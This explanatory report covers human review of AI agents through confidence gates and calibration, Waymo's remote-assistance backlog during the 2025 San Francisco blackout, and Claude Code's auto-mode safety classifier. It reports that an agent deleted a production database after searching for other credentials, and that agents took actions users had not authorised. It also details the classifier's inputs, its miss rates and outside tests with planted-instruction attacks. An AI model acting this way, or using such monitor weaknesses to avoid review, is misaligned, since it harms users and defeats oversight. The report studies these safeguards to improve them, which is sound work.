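
Results from a model this small are probably weak evidence of how well a large one can state its confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports tests on much stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Among the 10% of cases with the highest stated confidence, 90% were right. Selecting the top 10% by agreement among ten runs gave 87%, and selecting them by the paper's own estimator gave 98%. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, setting aside the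 10% of Gemini's runs that this estimator rated lowest raised the success rate from 80.5% to 89.2%. The rate would have been 89.4% if every run set aside had been a failure, so nearly all of them were. More than one in ten of the remaining runs still failed, which is twice the rate the refund shop can accept.

### Calibration error and the automation curve

Calibration error measures how far scores are from actual results. An analyst sorts cases into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of cases that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

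calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in the bin and N is the total. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes calibration error among twelve measures of how dependable an agent is. If the refund agent rates 600 cases at 0.97 and gets 85% right, and rates 400 at 0.70 and gets 68% right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.08. Only the 0.12 gap costs the shop money, because only those 600 cases pass the gate.

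A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful. An agent that rates every case 0.90 and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but no threshold can separate its good decisions from its bad ones. In the Gemma experiment, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the best predictor. Yet the predictor could release 62% of answers, while stated confidence could release none. Rescaling the predictor's scores reduced its calibration error to 0.006. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so it can't correct a bad ranking.

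A curve of error rate against automation rate is more useful for choosing a threshold. The analyst starts the threshold at the highest score, lowers it step by step, and records the share of cases released and the error rate among them. A score unrelated to correctness gives a flat line at the agent's overall error rate. For the best predictor in the Gemma experiment, the error rate was 3% when 38% of answers were released, 5% at 62%, 10% at 86%, and 19% when all were released.

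The error rates on this curve are averages over everything released, but the break-even formula applies to each case. When the release rate goes from 38% to 62%, the average error rises from 3% to 5%, but about 8% of the newly released answers are wrong. At the refund shop's prices, releasing each of these additional answers would lose about $8 on average to save a $5 review. The next slice, from 62% to 86%, is about 23% wrong. A manager who picks the point where average accuracy is 95% therefore automates too much.

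### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores of unknown quality into a guarantee. It produces a list of possible decisions that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. For the refund agent, which might pay, offer a replacement, offer store credit or refuse, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 past requests for which the right decision is known and which nobody used to train the agent.
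2. For each, take 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the right decision. A high number means the agent was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new request, list every decision whose number is at most 0.70, meaning the agent gives it a probability of at least 0.30.
5. If the list has exactly one entry, the agent carries it out. Otherwise a person decides.

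If the new request resembles the old ones, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. In general, with n past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the cutoff is the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the agent's probabilities are poor, but the lists then get longer and more cases go to people.

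KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that plan with a language model, used this rule to decide when a robot should ask for help.

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. A new returns policy breaks that assumption, as do fraudsters who have learned which stories get refunds. The guarantee is also an average over all requests, including those that go to a person. If half of the requests produce a single-entry list and every miss falls among them, the agent could be wrong in 20% of the cases it handles alone, and the 90% guarantee would still hold.

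### A gate with a tested error rate

The shop would rather control the error rate among the decisions the agent makes alone. Cho and Sun (2026) do this with a direct statistical test in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. One model, GPT-5.4-mini, answers questions about financial reports. A stronger one, GPT-6-luna, scores each answer and sends back comments, for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of rounds allowed, and Cho and Sun tested 30 combinations of these settings.

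For each combination, they take a sample of the answers it would release, count the errors, and calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%. At that rate, a sample of 100 answers would contain no errors only 0.6% of the time. The test has to be stricter when there are 30 rules, because a bad one could pass by luck. Cho and Sun's correction keeps the chance of approving any rule with an error rate of 5% or more at or below 10%. If no rule passes, every case goes to a person.

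Calibration used 7,495 questions, and the final check used another 1,000. After ten rounds, about 11% of the answers were still wrong. With 5,000 evaluated answers, the selected rule released answers to 24% of the questions on average, and 1.2% of those answers were wrong. A simpler rule with no calibration, which released an answer once it had scored at least 0.95 five times in a row, released answers to 77% of the questions with an error rate of 5.7%.

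At the refund shop's prices, the tested rule is better than the simple one. It costs about $408 per 100 cases, while the simple rule costs about $555 in errors and reviews. Reviewing every case costs $500, so the simple rule is worse than having no automation. Releasing every case would cost about $1,135 in errors.

The evaluations are expensive. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved a rule in only 3 of 30 trials. At $5 each, 5,000 evaluations cost $25,000, which the shop would recover after about 27,000 requests, or sooner if its staff were reviewing every refund anyway. The number required grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, which is how far the workflow's error rate falls below the permitted rate. In a simulation, a workflow with a margin of 5 percentage points needed 600 evaluations, and one with a margin of 1 point needed 16,300.

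The guarantee holds only while both models stay fixed, so it lapses if the supplier updates either one. The study also used cleaner data than a refund desk would have. Its evaluations came from benchmark answers that Cho and Sun corrected with software and their own checks. They removed 377 questions whose answers they couldn't establish, but customers send in many requests of that kind.

### From single steps to whole tasks

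A refund may take an agent twenty tool calls, and the chance of an error grows with each one. An agent that passes a 0.95 confidence threshold at every step could still fail most of its tasks. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, all twenty succeed only 36% of the time. To finish 95% of twenty-step tasks correctly, the agent would need to be right 99.7% of the time at each step.

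Multiplying the scores is unreliable because the result is too pessimistic if the agent corrects its mistakes and too optimistic if one mistake spoils the rest. Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong customer's order at step two. It can then read the order, apply the policy and calculate the amount correctly, with high confidence throughout, and still pay the wrong person. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes how an early bad choice can leave the agent sure of a wrong result, and proposes a predictor that reads the whole trajectory. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, also systematically make agents overconfident.

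*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell if a finished task succeeded, using 100 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. After each attempt, a second agent running on the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of tasks and predicted 73%. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 27% and predicted 61%, and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% and predicted 77%.

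The scores barely separated good repairs from bad ones. The reviewing agent rated a successful repair above a failed one between 51% and 58% of the time, depending on the model. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Estimates made during the work didn't help either, because Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

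Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 12 to 15 points on average and more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 a task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad repairs, so a simple rescaling could have had the same effect for free. For the other two models, they fell more for bad repairs, which would help a gate tell them from good ones, but the sample was again too small to be sure.

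All three models now have successors. A higher success rate alone would reduce the overconfidence, without making the confidence scores better at identifying failures. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that overall reliability, which includes the quality of confidence scores, had improved much less than accuracy.

Training can improve an agent's confidence scores. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, when its confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome of the task. The agent completed about 20% of its tasks, which were simulated household chores, both before and after training, but its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails.

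The ranking of steps by confidence provides better evidence. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent had become better at recognising which chores were too hard for it, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore. That would be enough to route difficult requests to people at the start, but not to let the agent pay refunds unchecked.

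### When the worst errors are confident ones

A confidence gate can't stop errors that score above the threshold, and there may be many of them. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that two small models gave with confidence scores of 0.95 or higher. Only about 74% were right. Discarding the least confident 30% of these answers raised accuracy to 79% for one model and 82% for the other. In the refund shop, all the answers scoring 0.95 or higher would have passed the gate, at an average loss of about $26 each.

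*Confidence Comes from Experience* reports more favorable results for confidence gates. The least confident fifth of cases contained half of all the errors, so reviewing that fifth would halve the number of mistakes. The total loss would fall by less than half if the remaining errors were more expensive than the ones people catch, as they may well be with refunds. A competent fraudster's claim fits the policy exactly and can pass without review, while an honest customer's muddled story gets a low confidence score.

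Critics of confidence gates therefore argue that an action's severity or reversibility should decide who handles it. In *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), for example, a language model, with help from people, scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility. The software takes a weighted average and multiplies it by 100. In the paper's sample settings, the agent may go ahead below 30, needs extra safeguards between 30 and 60, and must escalate above 60. In its worked example, submitting someone's personal data to an unfamiliar website scores 58, so the agent first confirms the e-mail address and the user's identity.

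Averaging is a weakness here because it can hide one serious risk. With five equally weighted dimensions, an action that scores 1.0 on irreversibility and 0.1 on everything else averages 28 out of 100, and the sample settings would approve it automatically. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread and recommends a targeted review when one dimension dominates, but a company has to build that into the gate. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because rare, catastrophic failures disappear in an average. A rule that sends every irreversible action above a certain value to a person would be safer. Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate AURA with a single case and give no error rates, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

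A made-up day at the refund shop tests the critics' argument. The agent handles 1,000 requests, and a mistake costs $40 on 900 of them and $1,000 on the other 100. The agent is right 90% of the time, a review costs $5 and catches every error, and 80% of cases of each size pass the confidence gate. In the third column, the confidence score is informative, and the agent is right on 95% of the cases that pass and 70% of the rest. In the last column, the score is worthless, and the agent is right on 90% of both groups.

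| Cases sent to a person | Reviews | Total cost, informative score | Total cost, worthless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $13,600 | $13,600 |
| All | 1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Low confidence | 200 | $6,440 | $11,880 |
| Large refunds | 100 | $4,100 | $4,100 |
| Low confidence or large | 280 | $2,840 | $4,280 |

The critics are right that severity should come first. Sending large refunds to a person for review costs less than the confidence gate, needs half as many reviews, and works equally well when the confidence score is worthless. But dropping confidence altogether would go too far, since an informative score saves nearly another third. The break-even formula gives the same answer as the last row if the shop uses each refund's own L.

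When a mistake would be very expensive, a person should decide, however confident the agent is. If an error would cost $100,000 and a review costs $5, skipping the review saves money only if the agent is right more than 99.995% of the time. To be 95% confident that it is, a company would have to watch it handle about 60,000 such cases without an error, and hardly any company has that many.

Making a decision reversible lowers L. If the shop holds each refund for two days so that staff can cancel most of the bad ones, an average error might cost $10 instead of $100, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.5. Adding this delay is likely to be easier than building a better confidence score.

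A severity rule needs facts from outside the agent, such as the amount and the receiving account. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database while working on what it thought was a staging problem, so it might have underestimated the severity. The shop also has to count each customer's total refunds, because a fraudster who discovers that only refunds above $500 go to a person can repeatedly ask for $490.

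The shop also has to check some of the refunds that pass the threshold, or it will never find out that a score of 0.97 means only 85% accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch recommend sending people a share of the high-confidence answers for this reason. Checking a random 2% of 20,000 such refunds means 400 checks and costs $2,000. About 12 of the 400 will be wrong if the scores are accurate, compared with about 60 if the true accuracy is 85%.

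## Waymo in the San Francisco power failure: many vehicles asking for help at once

A confidence gate works only if someone is free to handle the cases it escalates. On 20 December 2025, after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened the traffic lights there, many of Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for help at about the same time. Some stood at intersections until they received an answer.

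Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's blog post the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it can go, and a spike in these requests created a backlog.

### How a car asks for help

Waymo explained the design in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The car's software sends a question when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The question goes to an available remote assistant with the right certification. Some questions are simple, such as whether anyone is in the car, while others call for a path around an obstacle.

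The assistant can answer or suggest a path but can't steer or brake, and the car may reject the advice. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but it had never used the tool outside training. An exchange between car and assistant usually takes seconds. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

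What a car does while it waits for an answer seems to depend on the question. According to the letter to Markey, cars keep making their own decisions and resolve the vast majority of questions before anyone answers. However, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, that a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark signal waits until an assistant deals with the request.

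Waiting for help is a sensible default for one car on a quiet street, but in the power failure this safeguard did harm because cars waiting at intersections blocked traffic.

### The afternoon of 20 December

Some traffic signals were dark by noon. Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found one blocking traffic at 2:20 p.m. The cars' requests for help began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., around sunset, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

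*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) includes the city's records for that hour. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance dispatched at 5:14, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire in Chinatown. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders about that car at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about it, according to *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle story reprinted by Mass Transit.

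Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and up to 64 required someone to fetch the vehicle. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some.

San Francisco found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the city's staff were too busy to write reports, so the true number is probably higher. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had to move a car themselves, while the city documented at least four.

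### Why the queue grew

Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests a minute and the staff can answer 60. The queue grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 20 minutes (1,200 ÷ 60). If requests then fall to 50 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another two hours to clear.

In practice, if each waiting car has only one open request, the queue can't be longer than the number of cars. With 829 cars and the same staff, the longest wait would be about 14 minutes, which is still far too long for a car to be stopped in an intersection.

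A company that staffs for average demand plus a margin can usually keep up as long as requests are unrelated. If 50 independent requests arrive in an average minute, the number typically varies by about 7, the square root of 50. A minute with 100 or more would occur by chance about once in 6,000 years. A power failure invalidates this calculation because it makes hundreds of cars request help for the same reason. A larger fleet is normally an advantage because unrelated peaks tend to cancel out, but it becomes a disadvantage when requests share a cause, since the peak then grows with the number of cars.

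The outage also overloaded the backup. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. As in the PocketOS case, this was a common-cause failure, because the outage both stopped the cars and tied up the people who could have helped move them.

Still, the published figures don't fully explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had happened between noon and 5:55, and every one had prompted a request, assistants would have received about 20 requests a minute. Seventy assistants taking 30 seconds each could answer 140 a minute. Either the requests were heavily bunched, few assistants had the right certification, or each request took much longer than usual. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which may have slowed the answers. Waymo has not published the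 number of requests per minute or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### Ways to shorten it

The table applies some remedies to the example above. In every row, requests eventually fall to 50 a minute.

| Change | Longest queue | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; surge lasts 30 minutes | 1,200 | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
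| A quarter more staff | 750 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| A quarter fewer requests during the surge | 450 | 7.5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 40% fewer requests during the surge | 0 | None | None |
| Requests cut to 50 a minute after 5 minutes | 200 | 3.3 minutes | 20 minutes |

Waymo's main changes reduce the number of requests and the time it takes to notice a surge. By the end of January, it had an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. Waymo has given no figures for the effect of these changes. Fewer requests also mean fewer checks, and nobody can judge the effect of losing those checks without knowing how many mistakes they used to prevent.

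Zoox, a competitor, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This is close to a circuit breaker triggered by staff workload. It works for any cause of a surge, even an unforeseen one, whereas Waymo's blackout marking works only for blackouts.

The order in which remote assistance answers requests also matters. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted in a comment on the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Some cars may have to be freed before others, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. A first-come, first-served queue would also give a car in front of an ambulance the same priority as one at an empty crossing.

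Waymo had some warning from an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to its hotline without getting an effective response. The problem was addressed only after the mayor sent a text. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. A safeguard that works for a small fleet needs to be reviewed as the fleet grows, and Waymo apparently didn't review this one in time.

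### What regulators did in 2026

In January the CPUC asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo first claimed the number of stops was confidential, then released it three weeks later. San Francisco also wants the locations and durations of the stops, and has asked the state to require operators to write emergency plans and test them with local agencies. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail.

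California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April, after a revision that began well before the outage. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet. The rules set standards for remote staff, but requiring companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds doesn't guarantee that they will answer the cars' own requests for help.

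Companies must also report "immobilizations", including whether several of their cars were stuck at once. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines an immobilization as a car stopping in a traffic lane and needing someone to retrieve it or drive it. By that definition, more than 96% of December's long stops would not count, because the cars eventually drove on. The reports would omit a car that waits 15 minutes for an answer and then leaves, even though this is the failure that a queue of help requests produces.

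Waymo has had similar trouble since. In July the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The CPUC approved a large expansion of the service in August. Storms, like blackouts, affect many cars at once, and in November Waymo paused service in San Francisco again when several cars couldn't get through flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

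### How reliable is the person who answers?

Remote assistants can give wrong answers even when they respond promptly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

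The car acted correctly until it received the assistant's answer. Waymo's software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, but it accepted this false statement of fact. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the case as a reason to doubt that cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence. The assistant worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines doesn't explain this error.

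The break-even formula for confidence gates allowed for reviewers who miss errors, but reviewers can also spoil good decisions. Let p be the chance that the machine is right, r the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right decisions that the reviewer makes wrong. Review reduces the number of errors only if

(1 − p)r > ps

If the machine is right 90% of the time and the reviewer corrects 90% of its errors, review does more harm than good once the reviewer wrongly overturns more than 10% of the machine's correct decisions. A more accurate machine needs more accurate reviewers, because if it is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.9%.

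Nobody outside the companies can calculate this for robotaxis. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, and Waymo has published no error rate for its assistants. Waymo does measure their correctness and handling time, and it withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence. The best numbers on it come from medicine, where people also judge an image or a case quickly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was correct, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

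Training doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Scores on six cases were 85% when the chatbot's advice was sound and 73% when its advice on three of the cases contained planted errors.

Time pressure may matter more in a queue. In a pilot study, five radiologists read scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015, *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*). Major misses rose from 10% of scans to 27%. The figures are uncertain with so few radiologists, but a manager who clears a backlog by asking staff to hurry should expect more wrong answers.

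Fatigue has a smaller measured effect. Krupinski and colleagues tested 40 radiologists on bone images before and after a day's work (*Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, 2010). Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Waymo lets tired assistants log out at any time and passes their work to others. This is a good rule on an ordinary day, but during a surge every assistant who logs out lengthens the queue.

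Reviewers do catch errors, sometimes without knowing that the machine is faulty. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had miscalculated some risk scores. Staff deciding which calls to investigate were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had information the software lacked, including what the caller had told them. A remote assistant who sees only what the car's cameras show has less information, and could help more at a dark traffic signal if they also had a live map of the power failure.

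## Claude Code's automatic approval of actions

A person who reviews hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Anthropic found signs of this among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask for approval before running most commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), an Anthropic engineering post, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), also from Anthropic, puts the figure at 97%.

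Auto mode leaves approval to an action gate, in which a second model reviews the actions the agent proposes. Auto mode began as an option and became the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August. In later versions, every interactive session in a terminal or the editor VS Code starts in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists exceptions that still start with manual approval, including unattended runs.

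### What the prompts caught

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Other figures in the August post are more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual actions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

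Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

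The testers refused six commands that auto mode allowed. If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, so the human check would have added about half a percentage point to the share stopped. However, the testers were in a test environment with none of their own data at stake, and a developer would probably read a command aimed at their own database more carefully. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which makes the 89% hard to judge.

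### How the gate works

Many actions never reach the second model. File reads and searches skip it because they change nothing, and edits to files inside the project skip it because developers can review and undo them through version control. Users can also allow specific commands in advance, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model with a fixed set of instructions. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and skipping a required review. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent that gets a login error and starts searching for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did before it deleted a database.

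The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes tool output, because attackers can plant instructions in web pages and files. A separate check scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without tool output, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

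Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the explanations and the tool output, it did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March:

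| Test set | Size | After the quick stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

Like the second monitor in the invoice example, the reasoning stage reviews only what the first stage flagged. It removed about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that got through.

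When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, a circuit breaker stops the agent and hands control to a person, or ends the program if no one is connected to the session. Random false alarms should almost never trip it. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, it would block three given harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million times. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't or that the classifier keeps misreading a legitimate task.

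### False blocks over a session

The chance of at least one false block in n harmless actions is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ, where F is the false-alarm rate. If F is 0.4%, the chance over 200 actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the rate applies to every action. If the rate applies only to actions that reach the classifier, and half of the actions skip it, the chance falls to 33%.

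Actual sessions seem to have fewer interruptions. At Gusto, a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, roughly 10% of session transcripts contained a block, right or wrong. If each action had a 0.4% chance of being blocked, sessions of only 26 actions would reach that figure. Either Gusto's sessions are short, the blocks cluster in a few of them, or the rate there is lower.

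A false block in auto mode also causes little disruption, because the agent handles it and usually finds another way to do the task. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, as in the invoice example. The classifier would stop about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six would be correct. That ratio would be a problem if a person, rather than the agent, had to handle the blocks.

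### How uncertain the 17% is

A miss rate of 17% among 52 actions means that about nine got through. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions from small samples, gives the plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is 9% to 30%.

If an agent attempts 50 harmful actions, 8 or 9 would get through on average at a 17% miss rate, and the chance of stopping all 50 is about 1 in 11,000. At the low and high ends of the range for the miss rate, the average would be about 5 and 15.

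The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. If the unnoticed cases are subtler, the real miss rate is probably higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The March post describes auto mode as an improvement for people who had switched off the approval prompts, and arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

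### Results under other definitions of harm

In April, an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, examined whether users had authorised Claude Code's actions. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance on simulated systems, varying how precisely the requests named their targets. For each request, a fixed rule defined what the user had authorised. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's own jobs for that ticket in the right queue, and a change to anything else counted as harmful. Claude Opus judged the 253 resulting actions against these rules, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

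| Task | Harmful actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling computing jobs | 32 | 53% | 57 | 11% |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 93% | 4 | 25% |
| Deleting code branches | 22 | 77% | 10 | 20% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 75% | 40 | 33% |
| All | 142 | 81% | 111 | 20% |

At this miss rate, about 40 of 50 harmful actions would get through. The figure for restarting services is based on only four actions, so it means little. File deletion accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and the miss rate excluding file deletion is 64%.

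Some harmful actions went through because the classifier doesn't review edits to project files. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were harmful. Version control is a reasonable safeguard for source code, but some project files in these simulations held operational records. Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

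Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Their test deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and more than half of the actions in it were harmful, which is surely far from normal use. The test is still useful to a company whose agents do this kind of maintenance. More precise requests made no clear difference. On higher-risk targets, the gate missed 75% of harmful actions instead of 88%, but wrongly blocked 35% of harmless ones instead of 9%. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%.

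These tests used the gate as it was in the spring. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It also added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve even when the user asks.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with attacks before and after some of these changes, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks between the two tests. Among the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those that had previously succeeded and missed about 2% of those previously caught.

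Another outside evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, provides little evidence of how well the gate works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. The evaluation tried 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which planted instructions told the agent to do something harmful. With permission checks off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode.

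Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the modes were not assigned at random, so if developers chose manual approval for their riskiest work, the gap could appear even if the two methods were equally good.

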